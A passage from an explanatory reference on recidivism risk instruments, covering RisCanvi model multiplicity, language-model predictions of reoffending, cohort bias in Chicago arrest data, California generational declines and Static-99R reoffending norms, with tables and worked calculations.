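The review left out simpler models, so it does not show that black-box models are worse. It also excluded studies of reoffending in general. Researchers have compared interpretable and black-box models using criminal records from Florida and Kentucky. Several interpretable models predicted reoffending as well as the black-box ones, and better than either COMPAS or the short pretrial checklist that Kentucky used. Some of the interpretable models fit in a small table that a judge could check by hand.

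Neither kind of model could be used unchanged in the other state, and the researchers concluded that each place should train its own and update it over time. If a previous arrest is a stronger sign of risk in Kentucky than in Florida, for example, the model needs retraining on local data, not just recalibration.

### RisCanvi and the 78 models

Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009. It applies logistic regression to 43 attributes to predict whether a person will return to prison to serve a new sentence within five years of release. Twenty of the attributes are fixed, such as the age at which someone first offended, and 23 can change, such as education. Staff consider the resulting risk level, which is low, medium or high, in their evaluations for parole, prison conditions and rehabilitation.

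Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi's current training data. They compared RisCanvi with CatBoost, a gradient-boosting method that an outside audit had recommended as its replacement, and with SLIM, a scoring system that adds up whole-number points. They constrained SLIM so that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score. They tested all of them on the 1,881 people released in 2019:

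| | False negative rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 84% | 5% | 55% |
| CatBoost | 12% | 47% | 71% |
| SLIM | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 31% | 28% | 71% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of people who returned to prison that a model flagged and the share of people who did not return that it did not flag. RisCanvi's ordinary accuracy was 71.5%, but predicting that nobody would return would have been about 71% accurate. SLIM did about as well as CatBoost, so Singh and Castillo see little reason to adopt the more complex model. However, the table compares each model at only one cut-off. RisCanvi flags very few people, and a lower cut-off would catch more of those who return, so some of its disadvantage may come from the cut-off and not from how well it ranks people.

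The base rate had also fallen, from 44% among people released in 2010–2014 to 29% among those released in 2019. The five-year window for people released in 2015–2018 had not closed by the test year, so Singh and Castillo included only those who had already returned to prison in the training data. ProPublica's file had the same asymmetry, but here it affected only the training data, so the test figures are sound. It made returners 55% of the training cases, which can lead a model to overpredict returns to prison. Singh and Castillo kept the 2015–2018 cases because leaving them out lowered accuracy.

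Equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. Suppose one scoring system gives three points for an early first offence and one for a drug problem, and another does the reverse. They could make the same number of mistakes across 1,000 prisoners, but about different people. A man who first offended at 14 and does not use drugs might be above the cut-off in the first system and below it in the second.

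Singh and Castillo searched for scoring systems whose error on the training data was within one percentage point of the lowest they had found. They also required similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They found 78 such models, with noticeably different weights. For each person released in 2019, they calculated how often two randomly chosen models would make the same yes-or-no prediction.

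In the test set, pairs of models agreed about a person 91% of the time on average. The 78 models form 3,003 pairs, so if one model disagrees with the rest about someone, 77 pairs disagree and agreement is 97%. If the models split evenly, agreement is 49%. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of the people. For the other 30% or so, roughly 560 people, some models flagged the person and others did not. Given the overall average of 91%, agreement within this smaller group must average about 70%, which is what a split of 64 models to 14 would produce.

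Singh and Castillo consider this disagreement limited. If every model were wrong about 30% of the people and the errors were spread as evenly as possible, two models would agree only 57% of the time. In practice, the models mostly misjudged the same people and disagreed mainly about people close to the cut-off. That is reassuring about the instrument as a whole, but less so for the 560 people whose flags depend on which of 78 defensible models the agency happened to adopt. The experiment did not use RisCanvi's three levels, so it cannot show how many people's official level would change. All 78 models were also of one type, and earlier studies often found more disagreement on other data, including the COMPAS file.

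Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, so that a person is flagged only if all 78 agree. They base this on *favor rei*, the legal principle of deciding doubtful cases in favour of the accused. Compared with SLIM, the policy would have wrongly flagged about 200 fewer of the people released in 2019, but missed nearly 80 more who returned to prison. They acknowledge that missing more people reduces public safety, though the policy still missed far fewer than RisCanvi does now. They think the policy did well partly because the training data is missing non-returners.

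The argument applies to punitive decisions, where a high score harms the prisoner. If the score decided who got a place on a treatment programme, using each person's lowest score could deny help to people who need it. An agency would also have to fix the set of models in advance, because adding a model can lower a person's score but never raise it.

Even a careful policy for the score does not determine how people will use it. Singh and Castillo cite press reports that, in some cases, prosecutors opposed parole by quoting a high RisCanvi rating that Catalan prison staff had already lowered, with reasons.

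### Asking language models

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can make a prediction without training on local arrest records. A researcher describes the person in words and asks for an answer. In one example, *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) describes an 18-year-old with six arrests, no high school diploma and no job during the year, and has the model predict whether he will be rearrested within three years. The reference class is whatever the model learned about such people in training, and nobody can state its base rate or outcome window.

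In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo whether each of 1,000 Broward defendants would reoffend, using the same defendants and question that Dressel and Farid had given to untrained people. The models did no better than COMPAS or the untrained people, though their average accuracy was within two percentage points of COMPAS. All three predicted reoffending more often than the base rate of 48%, and they overpredicted most for Hispanic defendants.

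The models' answers also changed for reasons that had little to do with risk. Accuracy rose when the researchers added a photograph, even though the photographs came from a research database and did not show the defendants. Mallari and colleagues suspect that adding any image changes how the model answers. Telling a model to ignore race and treat discrimination as illegal could drastically reduce the number of "yes" answers. These models are now old, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of newer ones, but an agency would still need to check whether small changes in wording alter people's scores.

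A model that overpredicts can still rank cases well. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model on many kinds of prediction, not only crime. The models often ranked cases well but misjudged the absolute level of risk. An agency could correct the level by recalibrating on local outcomes, but this would require the same follow-up data as any other instrument.

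A language model's general knowledge may add little to predictions of recidivism when the model is given only the usual variables. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) added a language model's predictions to a regression that already contained the recorded attributes and a random forest's forecasts, and found that the language model's predictions added no explanatory power.

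These models may be better used to analyze text, which can contain information that no checklist records. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) converted messages people wrote while staying in a treatment community into numerical summaries and found these very useful for predicting recidivism. Prediction still required training on known outcomes.

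The strongest result for language models so far comes from *Computational Clinical Judgment* (2026), by Hannah Laqueur of the University of California, Davis, and Ryan Copus, a law professor at the University of Missouri–Kansas City. They asked seven language models to assess the risk of rearrest from 113 transcripts of parole hearings. GPT-5 predicted rearrest better than a statistical model trained on 4,000 cases using 91 items from administrative records, although nobody had trained GPT-5 specifically to predict arrests.

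This is a real advance on the earlier results, but 113 cases is a small test. If 30% of those people were rearrested, an AUC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about 0.11. The margin on the difference between two models would probably be smaller because both assessed the same people, but testing seven models makes it more likely that one will do well by chance. The models also used different data: GPT-5 was given the hearing transcripts, while the statistical model used administrative records. GPT-5's advantage may come from what prisoners and commissioners said, and a conventional model trained on enough transcripts might find some of the same information.

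Laqueur and Copus also found that the reasons GPT-5 gave did not reliably explain its predictions. In earlier work with a statistical model, they had proposed using algorithms to find problems in the parole system, such as boards keeping low-risk people in prison, rather than to replace the boards (described in UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions*, 2023). Unreliable reasons do less damage in an audit of many cases than in a single hearing, where a prisoner might spend his time rebutting a reason that had no effect on his score.

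## Chicago birth cohorts: how older data overpredict later arrests

Unlike the teams in the Georgia contest, agencies have to apply their models to people from later years than the training data. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) trained models on Chicagoans born between 1979 and 1988, then used them to predict arrests among Chicagoans born in the mid-1990s. The models overpredicted the risk of arrest by as much as 89%.

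They call this cohort bias, the systematic error that arises when someone applies a model trained on people born in one period to people born in another. (Researchers at the University of Chicago and Cornell University published an article of the same title in the same journal that week.)

### One model, two cohorts

The data come from the Project on Human Development in Chicago Neighborhoods, which began in the mid-1990s. Its staff screened about 35,000 households and enrolled more than 6,200 children, from newborns to 18-year-olds (Neil, Sampson and Nagin, 2021, *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*). Between 2011 and 2013, researchers reinterviewed a random sample from four of the age groups. They later used names and dates of birth to match these 1,057 people to Illinois arrest records through the end of 2020.

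The older cohort combines the three groups who were 9, 12 and 15 years old when the study began, and the younger cohort is the group who were babies. The published results imply that the older cohort had about 700 people and the younger about 350.

Montana and colleagues predicted whether a person would be arrested at least once between the ages of 17 and 24. They used two sets of predictors, measured at about the same ages in both cohorts. The "classic" set contains sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, and the marital status and immigrant generation of the child's caregiver. The full set has 35 attributes, including aggression, parental education and the rate of violent crime in the neighbourhood.

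They trained four types of model on each set: a logistic regression, a random forest, and two variants of logistic regression called lasso and ridge, which shrink the weights to avoid fitting chance patterns. All eight combinations overpredicted arrests in the younger cohort. These are the results for the two that the paper reports in most detail:

| | Classic set, logistic regression | Full set, lasso |
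|---|---|---|
| Calibration slope, older cohort | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Calibration slope, younger cohort | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Overprediction, younger cohort | 89% | 56% |
| AUC, older cohort | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| AUC, younger cohort | 0.669 | 0.712 |

To get the calibration slope, Montana and colleagues plotted each person's outcome (1 for an arrest, 0 for none) against the predicted probability and fitted a straight line through zero. If the slope is *b*, then

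observed rate ≈ *b* × predicted risk

A perfectly calibrated model has a slope of 1. If the slope *b* is lower, the predictions are too high by a factor of 1/*b*. The logistic regression's slope of 0.53 means its predictions were 89% too high (1/0.53 = 1.89), and the lasso's slope of 0.64 means its predictions were 56% too high (1/0.64 = 1.56). Among people to whom the logistic regression gave a 40% risk, only about 21% were arrested. People with high predictions affect the fitted line more than people with low ones, so these percentages mostly describe errors in the high predictions.

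The predictors captured very little of the decline in arrests. In an earlier paper on the same sample, Neil and Sampson found that the chance of arrest was 96% higher in the older cohort than in the younger, according to Harvard Gazette's *Best predictor of arrest rates?* (2021). An agency that ignored every attribute and gave everyone the older cohort's base rate would therefore have overpredicted the younger cohort's arrests by roughly 96%, and the logistic regression did only slightly better.

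The models' rankings lost less accuracy than their predicted probabilities. The full model's AUC fell by less than 0.02, so an agency that monitored only the AUC would probably have concluded that the instrument was still working.

Montana and colleagues argue that a person's level of risk matters more than their ranking, because the harm from a mistake depends on the actual likelihood of the outcome. The riskiest person in a low-risk group may still pose little risk. This argument works well for decisions such as detention, where an official should ask whether the risk is high enough to justify locking someone up. It is weaker when an agency has 50 programme places to give to the 50 people most at risk.

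Even then, the level of risk affects what the programme is worth. If it cut each child's chance of arrest by a quarter, it would spare about eight of every 100 children an arrest at a risk of 32%, but four at a risk of 16%. Montana and colleagues raise this problem about the Perry preschool programme. An earlier analysis put that programme's benefits at more than seven times its costs, but the children in the study were born around 1960, just before a long rise in crime. That ratio might not hold for children born before a decline.

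### Who ends up in the top quarter

The choice of training cohort also changed the risk rankings. For each combination of model and predictors, Montana and colleagues ranked the younger cohort twice, first with a model trained on the older cohort and then with one trained on the younger cohort. On average, 53% of the people in the riskiest quarter of one ranking were also in the riskiest quarter of the other. The overlap ranged from 44% to 64%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. In a cohort of 350, the model trained on the older cohort would put 88 people in the riskiest quarter, and about 40 of them would not be there under the newer model.

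Montana and colleagues attribute this to cohort bias because the overlap was much higher, 65% to 98%, when they compared different methods on the older cohort. That comparison isn't conclusive, because the different methods were all trained on the same older people, whereas the two rankings of the younger cohort came from models trained on different people. Two models trained on separate random samples of a few hundred people from the same cohort would also disagree to some extent by chance, so some of the missing overlap is probably sampling noise. Splitting the older cohort in half and training a model on each half would have provided a better benchmark.

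The overprediction itself is much harder to explain away, because it appeared in every group they examined:

- **Race and ethnicity.** The logistic regression's slopes in the younger cohort ranged from 0.45 to 0.60 across three groups (Black people, Latinos, and white people combined with others), which means overprediction of 67% to 122%. The largest error was for white people and others. Cohort bias is therefore not simply a form of racial bias, although the same percentage error adds more points to the scores of a group that already has higher predicted risks.
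- **Prior arrest.** Most real instruments rely heavily on criminal history. When the models also had a record of arrests at 17 and 18 and had to predict arrests from 19 to 24, the slopes improved to 0.60 and 0.74. That still means overprediction of 67% and 35%. Using arrests from 17 to 21 to predict the next three years gave similar results.
- **Low self-control.** The models also overpredicted for people more than two standard deviations above average on low self-control. This test adds little, because such a group would contain fewer than ten members of the younger cohort if the scores followed a bell curve. But Montana and colleagues got similar results for the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, which is a much larger group.

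### A lower intercept and different weights

If only the base rate had changed, an agency could fix the model by lowering its intercept. Montana and colleagues tested whether this was the case by training a separate logistic regression on each cohort and comparing the weights. The table shows most of these weights. A low *p*-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between cohorts.

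| | Older cohort | Younger cohort | *p*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.77 | −1.70 | below 0.001 |
| Male | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Low self-control | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Latino | 0.43 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Family poverty | 0.21 | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| Single caregiver | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.007 |
| Divorced, separated or widowed caregiver | −0.10 | 0.45 | 0.002 |
| First-generation immigrant caregiver | −0.50 | 0.45 | 0.001 |

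The standard errors suggest that each attribute is scaled so that zero is the average and one unit is a standard deviation. If so, the intercepts imply that an average person's risk of arrest fell from about 32% in the older cohort to about 16% in the younger one. The weights for being male and for low self-control hardly changed, but several others did. The weight for having a first-generation immigrant caregiver changed sign, so that it lowered the predicted risk in the older cohort but raised it in the younger one.

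Consider two people who are average in every other way. A has an immigrant caregiver and is one unit above the average on that attribute, while B does not and is one unit below it. The published weights give these risks:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the older cohort | 22% | 43% |
| The same model with the younger cohort's intercept | 10% | 23% |
| Model trained on the younger cohort | 22% | 10% |

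Lowering the intercept brings the predicted risks down to a plausible level but assigns them to the wrong people. Changing the intercept cannot move A above B, because it shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount. Lowering all scores uniformly, as researchers did when they applied a Swedish instrument in the Netherlands, has the same limit.

The younger cohort's weight for having an immigrant caregiver is 0.45, with a standard error of 0.23, so it is only just distinguishable from zero. There is strong evidence that having an immigrant caregiver stopped lowering the risk of arrest, but only weak evidence that it began to raise it. Montana and colleagues also note that which weights shift depends on the other variables in the model. For example, being Latino and having an immigrant caregiver probably overlap a lot in Chicago, which can make it hard to separate their effects in a regression.

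Recalibration would still be worth doing. The full model ranked the younger cohort almost as well as the older one, so most of its measurable error was in the overall level of predicted risk, which an agency can correct as soon as it has recent outcomes. To correct the order in which the model ranks people, the agency would have to retrain it.

### How much of the decline was policing

A model that overpredicts arrests may overpredict offending by a different amount. Harvard Gazette reports that Neil and Sampson attributed about half of the gap between the cohorts to changes in law enforcement and the rest to changes in behaviour. Suppose arrests fall from 40 per 100 people in an older cohort to 20 in a younger one, and half of the fall happens because police stop making arrests for some conduct. Under the old policing, the younger cohort would have had 30 arrests per 100 people. A forecast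 of 40 is then 100% too high for arrests, but only 33% too high for the conduct that used to lead to them.

How much of the fall in arrests reflects less offending differs by type of crime. Harvard Gazette's *New factor in predicting who becomes criminal* (2026), an interview with Sampson, reports that Chicago drug arrests fell 70% between 1995 and 2021, while drug use stayed flat. Sampson's own summaries put the fall at about 90%. Arrests for disorder fell even more. By contrast, Sampson's *What We Get Wrong About Crime, Character, and Responsibility* attributes the fall in arrests for violence and property crime mainly to people committing fewer of these crimes.

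Montana and colleagues got nearly identical results when they left out drug arrests. This rules out drug policing as the main cause of the overprediction, but not policing in general, because the data still included disorder arrests, which also depend heavily on police discretion.

Neil, Sampson and Nagin looked at the number of arrests instead of whether someone had any. They used a statistical model that sorts people into groups with similar arrest histories as they age, and it found three:

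| | Share of older cohort | Share of younger cohort | Arrests per person aged 17–24, older | Arrests per person aged 17–24, younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74% | 88% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 21% | 9% | 2.44 | 2.52 |
| High | 5% | 4% | 10.88 | 8.07 |

Overall, the older cohort averaged 1.16 arrests per person at these ages and the younger cohort 0.61. The younger cohort would have averaged 1.00 if it had been divided among the groups in the same proportions as the older one, and 0.77 if it had kept its own proportions but had the older cohort's arrest rates within each group. So about two-thirds of the decline came from a smaller share of people being in the groups with frequent arrests, and about a third from fewer arrests within the groups.

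Almost all of the decline within groups was in the high group, and almost all of it was in drug arrests, which fell from 3.7 per person in the older cohort to 1.3 in the younger. Arrests for violence in that group went from 1.5 per person to 1.7, so the most frequently arrested young people were apparently no less violent than before.

Differences in upbringing do not explain the gap between the cohorts, which grew when Neil and colleagues controlled for self-control, parental welfare receipt, sex, race and immigrant generation. Cohort also mattered more than some classic risk factors. Being in the older cohort lowered the probability of belonging to the low group by 16 percentage points, compared with 7 points for growing up in a household on welfare.

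The decline was also larger for disadvantaged children. About 70% of those born in the 1980s had been arrested by their mid-twenties, compared with about a quarter of those born in the mid-1990s. The change for more advantaged children was moderate. This is consistent with the weight for family poverty, which was positive in the older cohort and close to zero in the younger. A model trained on the older cohort would therefore give poverty too much weight when predicting arrests in the younger one.

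### California's young adults

Data from California show a similar change on a much larger scale than in Chicago. Researchers at the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) analyzed statewide records of violent felony arrests from 1980 to 2020. They chose these crimes because police have less discretion over them and California's sentencing reforms had not directly targeted them.

Between 1994 and 2019, such arrests fell from 1,712 to 840 per 100,000 people aged 18 to 22, while the rate rose among people in their late thirties and older. Arrests had always peaked in the late teens or early twenties, but in 2019 they peaked in the late twenties and early thirties. By 2018, 18-year-olds had a lower rate than adults in general.

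That is a serious problem for instruments that treat youth as one of the best signs of risk. In the hypothetical formula at the start of this reference, each year below the average age of 34 adds 0.05 to the log-odds, so an 18-year-old has more than double the odds of arrest of an otherwise similar 34-year-old. A similar weight estimated from California arrests in the 1990s would overstate the risk of 18-year-olds today and could understate that of people in their thirties. Lowering everyone's score to correct the first error would make the second worse.

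PPIC estimates that people born in 1993 or later have a violent felony arrest rate 20% to 25% lower than earlier generations, after adjusting for age and for changes that affected everyone. Because birth year equals calendar year minus age, no dataset can fully separate the effects of all three. To make the estimate, PPIC's researchers assumed that general conditions stayed the same within each five-year period.

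In the Chicago comparison too, "cohort bias" may partly reflect the years in which people were at risk of arrest rather than the years in which they were born, because the older cohort was aged 17 to 24 between about 1996 and 2012 and the younger between 2011 and 2020. An agency would need to know which, because it would have to adjust everyone's scores if general conditions had changed, but only younger people's if the change was between generations.

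### From a city's children to people in the justice system

The Chicago sample represents the city's children, most of whom police never arrested. Courts and prisons use risk assessment instruments on people who already have a charge or a conviction, and whose base rates may have changed less. In California, the generational decline came entirely from fewer people being arrested for violent felonies. Those who were arrested had slightly more such arrests per year than in the past. The medium group in Chicago also had about the same number of arrests in both cohorts, though partly because the model used arrests to form the groups.

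If fewer people enter the justice system but those who do are as active as before, an instrument for parolees could stay calibrated while one for schoolchildren becomes badly miscalibrated. Consistent with this, adding prior arrests reduced the overprediction in Chicago. But rates have also changed among people leaving prison, as in Illinois in the 1930s and Catalonia in the 2010s. Montana and colleagues call for similar studies of people with arrest or conviction records.

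The sample is also small. The calibration slope for each racial group in the younger cohort is based on perhaps 80 to 140 people. The arrest records cover only Illinois, and the researchers lost touch with some of the original children. *Augmenting, Analyzing, and Archiving Criminal Trajectories in Four Birth Cohorts* (Sampson, 2025) names this loss as a limitation. These problems make the exact figure of 89% uncertain, but they are unlikely to have produced the whole effect, because California's statewide records also show a large decline.

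Old data overpredicted arrests in Chicago because arrests fell for most of these years. If arrests rose, old data would underpredict them, and agencies would release people on scores that were too low. Montana and colleagues note that many of the declines have since levelled off or reversed. The younger cohort lived through a surge in gun violence in its late teens and early twenties, and by their mid-twenties its members were victims of it about as often as people born in the 1980s had been. A forecast based on the calm years of their childhood would not have predicted this.

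### The character trap

In *Marked by Time*, Sampson (2026) builds a broader argument on these findings. Criminologists have tended to explain crime by either individual propensity or social position, according to the Washington Free Beacon's review of the book, *Crime and the Criminologists*. Sampson argues that both explanations neglect when a person was born, which he calls the "birth lottery of history".

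He warns of a "character trap", in which officials treat an arrest record as evidence of a fixed criminal character when it partly reflects policing and crime at the time. They deny the person bail or parole, and employers and landlords turn the person away. With fewer ties and opportunities, the person becomes more likely to offend, which seems to confirm the original judgment. An instrument trained on an older cohort could reinforce this cycle by giving people in younger cohorts inflated risk scores.

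The inflated scores are well documented. There is also evidence that an early arrest can do lasting damage. In the Chicago sample, people arrested as minors were 20 to 30 percentage points less likely to graduate from a four-year college, after controlling for other differences. But nobody in these studies received a score from Montana and colleagues' models, so the data can't show whether an inflated score leads to more crime.

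Sampson's favourite example is self-control. People born in the 1980s with high self-control had about the same arrest rate at age 20 as people born in the 1990s with low self-control. He concludes that self-control does not mean the same thing across time. The weights suggest a simpler explanation, that the baseline risk of arrest fell while the effect of self-control barely changed. Low self-control raised the log-odds of arrest by 0.30 in the older cohort and 0.33 in the younger. Self-control remained about as useful for distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk people within a cohort, but became a much poorer guide to any person's actual chance of arrest. This supports Sampson's warning about absolute risk, but not the idea that self-control itself had become a different kind of predictor.

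His explanations for the decline are less certain. He points to urban revitalization, immigration, community organizations, less unsupervised time and a sharp fall in exposure to lead. These changes happened together, so their effects are hard to separate. Marginal Revolution's *Marked by Time* (2025) also asks whether the estimates would hold in other data.

In an essay for Vital City, Sampson argues for spending less effort on predicting who will offend and more on the conditions that prevent crime. He writes that humans are biased too, and he does not want to abolish risk assessment or individual responsibility. Montana and colleagues likewise say that they are not questioning the value of risk assessment instruments, and they leave open how well judges and police update their beliefs. A judge who learned the job in the 1990s may also overestimate the risk of someone born in 1995.

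### Three ways to correct for cohort bias

Montana and colleagues propose three remedies, which an agency could combine. The first is to measure the social forces that affect a whole cohort and include them as predictors. They tried adding neighbourhood data, such as poverty and home ownership, from three points in each person's childhood, but this did not reduce the overprediction. People who grow up in the same city in the same years experience most of the same social forces, so a model trained on them has little variation to estimate how much each one matters. It would need data from many cohorts, and few studies have followed more than one.

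The second is to give recent cases more weight in training. For example, an agency could halve a case's weight for every five years of age, so that a ten-year-old case counts a quarter as much as a new one. The model would then follow changes in the predictors' weights as well as in the base rate. But discounting old cases leaves less data to learn from, which makes the estimates noisier, and the right discount rate depends on how fast society is changing. Montana and colleagues say the method still needs testing.

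The third and simplest remedy is to update instruments frequently. They report that agencies commonly go ten years or more without updating an instrument, and New York City left its pretrial instrument unchanged from 2003 to 2020. PPIC also recommends adjusting instruments for the decline among younger generations. Nobody knows yet how often instruments need to be updated.

Updating a model can't remove the delay caused by the outcome window. To predict arrests between 17 and 24, an agency needs training data on people who have already turned 25. Even if it retrained the model every year, the youngest people in the data would be eight years older than the 17-year-olds it was assessing, a gap within the range of six to 17 years that separated the Chicago cohorts. A one-year window would shrink the gap to about one year, but fewer people would be arrested within it, so the estimates would be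 less precise. Ohlin's method of updating from first-year parole violations offers a compromise, provided that the relation between early and later violations stays the same.

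## Static-99R: one score, different reoffending rates

Static-99R, a checklist for men convicted of sexual offences, ranks men by their risk of reoffending moderately well almost everywhere researchers have tested it. But men with the same score have reoffended at quite different rates in different samples, much as people in Chicago with the same attributes had different risks of arrest depending on when they were born.

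*How Public Registries Obscure Sexual Recidivism Risk* (Hanson, Marquez Alcala and Prescott, 2025) describes Static-99R as the most researched and most widely used tool for predicting sexual reoffending. The reoffending rate linked to a score matters most in civil commitment, which lets a court detain a person after his sentence ends, usually because he is "likely" to reoffend. By 2015, 20 US states and the District of Columbia had some form of it.

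### Ten items and a table of rates

Karl Hanson and David Thornton created the original Static-99 by merging two shorter checklists, according to Public Safety Canada's *Static-99R Coding Rules* (2016). The revised version appeared in 2009 with new points for age. Evaluators give 1 point to men under 35 at release, falling to −3 for men of 60 or over, and between 0 and 3 points for earlier sexual offences. Each of the other eight items adds one point if it applies:

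- he has never lived with a partner for two years
- he has a conviction for non-sexual violence alongside the current sexual offence
- he has an earlier conviction for non-sexual violence
- he has four or more earlier sentencing dates
- he has a conviction for a sexual offence without physical contact
- he has had a victim who was not a relative
- he has had a victim who was a stranger
- he has had a male victim

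The total runs from −3 to 12. A 30-year-old man who has never lived with a partner and whose only victim was a woman he did not know would score 4. He gets one point for his age, one for his relationship history and two for the victim, who was both a stranger and unrelated to him. If he were 60 at release, he would score 0.

An evaluator converts the score into a rate using a table of norms, which are reoffending rates from past samples. *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021) has two such tables. One comes from 12 "routine" samples that roughly represent everyone convicted of sexual offences in some correctional system. The other comes from five samples of men whom officials had already identified as high in risk or need.

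| Score | Routine, 5 years | High risk/need, 5 years | Routine, 20 years | High risk/need, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 7.2% | 4.5% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 11.3% | 8.9% | 22.3% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 17.2% | 32.2% |
| 6 | 17.6% | 25.7% | 31.2% | 44.5% |
| 8 | 31.0% | 36.3% | 50.3% | 58.0% |

The 20-year figures are projections. Reoffending here means a new charge or conviction for any sexual offence, including non-contact offences, although about half of the samples recorded only convictions.

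The five-year rates come from logistic regressions. The published figures imply roughly these equations, where *p* is the five-year risk and *s* is the score:

Routine: log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = −3.78 + 0.372*s*

High risk/need: log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = −2.56 + 0.25*s*

At the median score of 2, the odds of reoffending are about 2.6 times as high in the second group as in the routine group. The gap closes as scores rise, because each point multiplies the odds by about 1.45 in the routine group and only 1.28 in the second group. By a score of 10, both tables give a reoffending rate of about 48%. The groups therefore differ in more than their base rates, since a difference in base rates alone would keep the odds ratio the same at every score.

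Static-99R's AUC is about 0.70, close to that of COMPAS. In *Absolute recidivism rates predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R* (2012), Helmus, Hanson and colleagues noted that much research had examined how well such tools rank people, but almost none had examined whether the tools' predicted reoffending rates are reliable. Their meta-analysis found that the reoffending rates for the same score varied across samples.

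### Why the rates differ

Part of the variation comes from which men researchers study. Helmus (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted*, explains that high-risk men are overrepresented in research because prisons and intensive treatment programmes keep the most detailed files. Nobody has assembled a sample of men preselected as low-risk. Across 20 varied studies, 9% of men reoffended within five years, compared with about 7% in the routine samples, 6% in an Austrian prison population and 4% among more than 17,000 men in Texas.

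Two men who both score 2 can face different risks. Different mixes of high- and low-scoring men could produce those overall rates, but they can't explain this difference. Helmus reports that the leading explanation is dynamic risk factors, changeable problems that Static-99R does not measure. Officials may pick men for intensive programmes partly because of these problems.

STABLE-2007, a companion scale that measures some of these problems, allows a rough check. ATSA's *Obtaining more precise risk estimates from Static-99R STABLE-2007 combinations* adds 0.0677 to the log-odds of reoffending for each STABLE point, with the Static-99R score held constant. In the sample it uses to set the base rate, a man with a Static-99R score of 2 and a STABLE score of 7 has a 7.5% risk over five years. With a STABLE score of 14, his risk would be about 11.5%, a substantial difference for men with the same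 Static-99R score. But to explain the whole gap between the routine and high-risk tables at a Static-99R score of 2, the high-risk group's STABLE scores would have to average about 14 points higher, on a scale that goes up to 26. Something else probably contributes, or STABLE doesn't measure everything that officials notice.

Reoffending rates also vary with the period, though the evidence is mixed. In an earlier analysis, Helmus found that the year of release, the type of offence and the definition of reoffending did not meaningfully explain the variation between samples. But the developers replaced the original Static-99 norms because newer samples had lower rates. The original norms reflected reoffending in the 1970s and 1980s, according to *Alice In Actuarial-Land*, a critique of the changes.

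Treatment is harder to assess. Public Safety Canada says that most of the norm samples included both treated and untreated men, or the number treated was unknown. Men who complete treatment reoffend less on average, but there are few high-quality studies, and completing treatment does not lower a man's Static-99R score.

The norms also leave out offences that the authorities never detect. Helmus takes 10% as a rough estimate of the share of sexual offences that victims report to police. The records should miss a smaller share of reoffenders than of offences, because a man who offends repeatedly has more chances of being caught. If each offence had an independent 10% chance of detection, a man who committed ten would have a 65% chance of being caught (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In one set of models that Helmus reviews, a recorded reoffending rate of 15% over five years corresponds to a true rate of between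 19% and 82%, depending on the assumptions. She doubts the highest figures, partly because the models assume that men already known to police are no easier to catch than anyone else.

### New norms and newer samples

Public Safety Canada says that the 2003 Static-99 norms are obsolete and that evaluators should not use them. It also warns that the 2009 norms for the unrevised scale substantially overestimate reoffending by men aged 60 or over, a problem that the new age points in Static-99R were meant to fix. Static-99R first had four reference groups, which its developers later reduced to two. When they revised the high-risk norms, they left out a large sample from Bridgewater, Massachusetts. *The 2015 static-99r* objects that this exclusion made the remaining group much smaller and its estimates less precise, and offers alternative tables that include the sample.

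The 2021 workbook updated the five-year routine norms and added ten-year norms and more American data. But many of the men in the norms left custody decades ago. In the eight routine samples that Helmus and colleagues use to compare relative risks, the median year of release was 1997. A Dutch government inspectorate has also criticised the scale's validation data as old.

Recent data suggest that the routine norms may now be too high for Michigan. Hanson and colleagues analyzed the state's entire sex offender register, which listed 45,145 people in January 2023. Of those released between 2010 and 2014, 2.9% were convicted of a new sexual offence within five years. The rate in the routine norms is 6.7%, and imprisoned Michigan registrants had a similar spread of Static-99R scores to the men in the norms. The comparison exaggerates the error somewhat, because Michigan counted only convictions.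 It also covers only the overall rate, not the rate at each score.

The Michigan rate was higher, 4.9%, for people released between 1995 and 1999. Some of this fall may be an artefact, because the file lists only people still on the register in 2023. People from the 1990s whose registration had ended would be missing, but those who reoffended would generally still be listed because a second offence generally brings lifetime registration. That would inflate the older group's rate. However, Hanson and colleagues point out that other studies have also found declines, including in Canada, which has never had a public register.

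The norms were more accurate in Australia. Thornton's *How Well Does the Static-99R Work with Australian Aboriginal Men?* describes a 2024 study of 4,068 men in New South Wales. The routine norms predicted 1.32 times as many reoffenders as there were among Aboriginal men and 1.14 times as many among other men, though neither ratio differed clearly from 1. The AUC was 0.68 for Aboriginal men and 0.78 for the others, but it was 0.71 for a group of non-Aboriginal men chosen to have similar scores. So most of the difference arose because few Aboriginal men had low scores, which meant their scores varied less. Thornton, who helped create the scale, thinks the results support using it, but he also says it may be failing to identify low-risk Aboriginal men.

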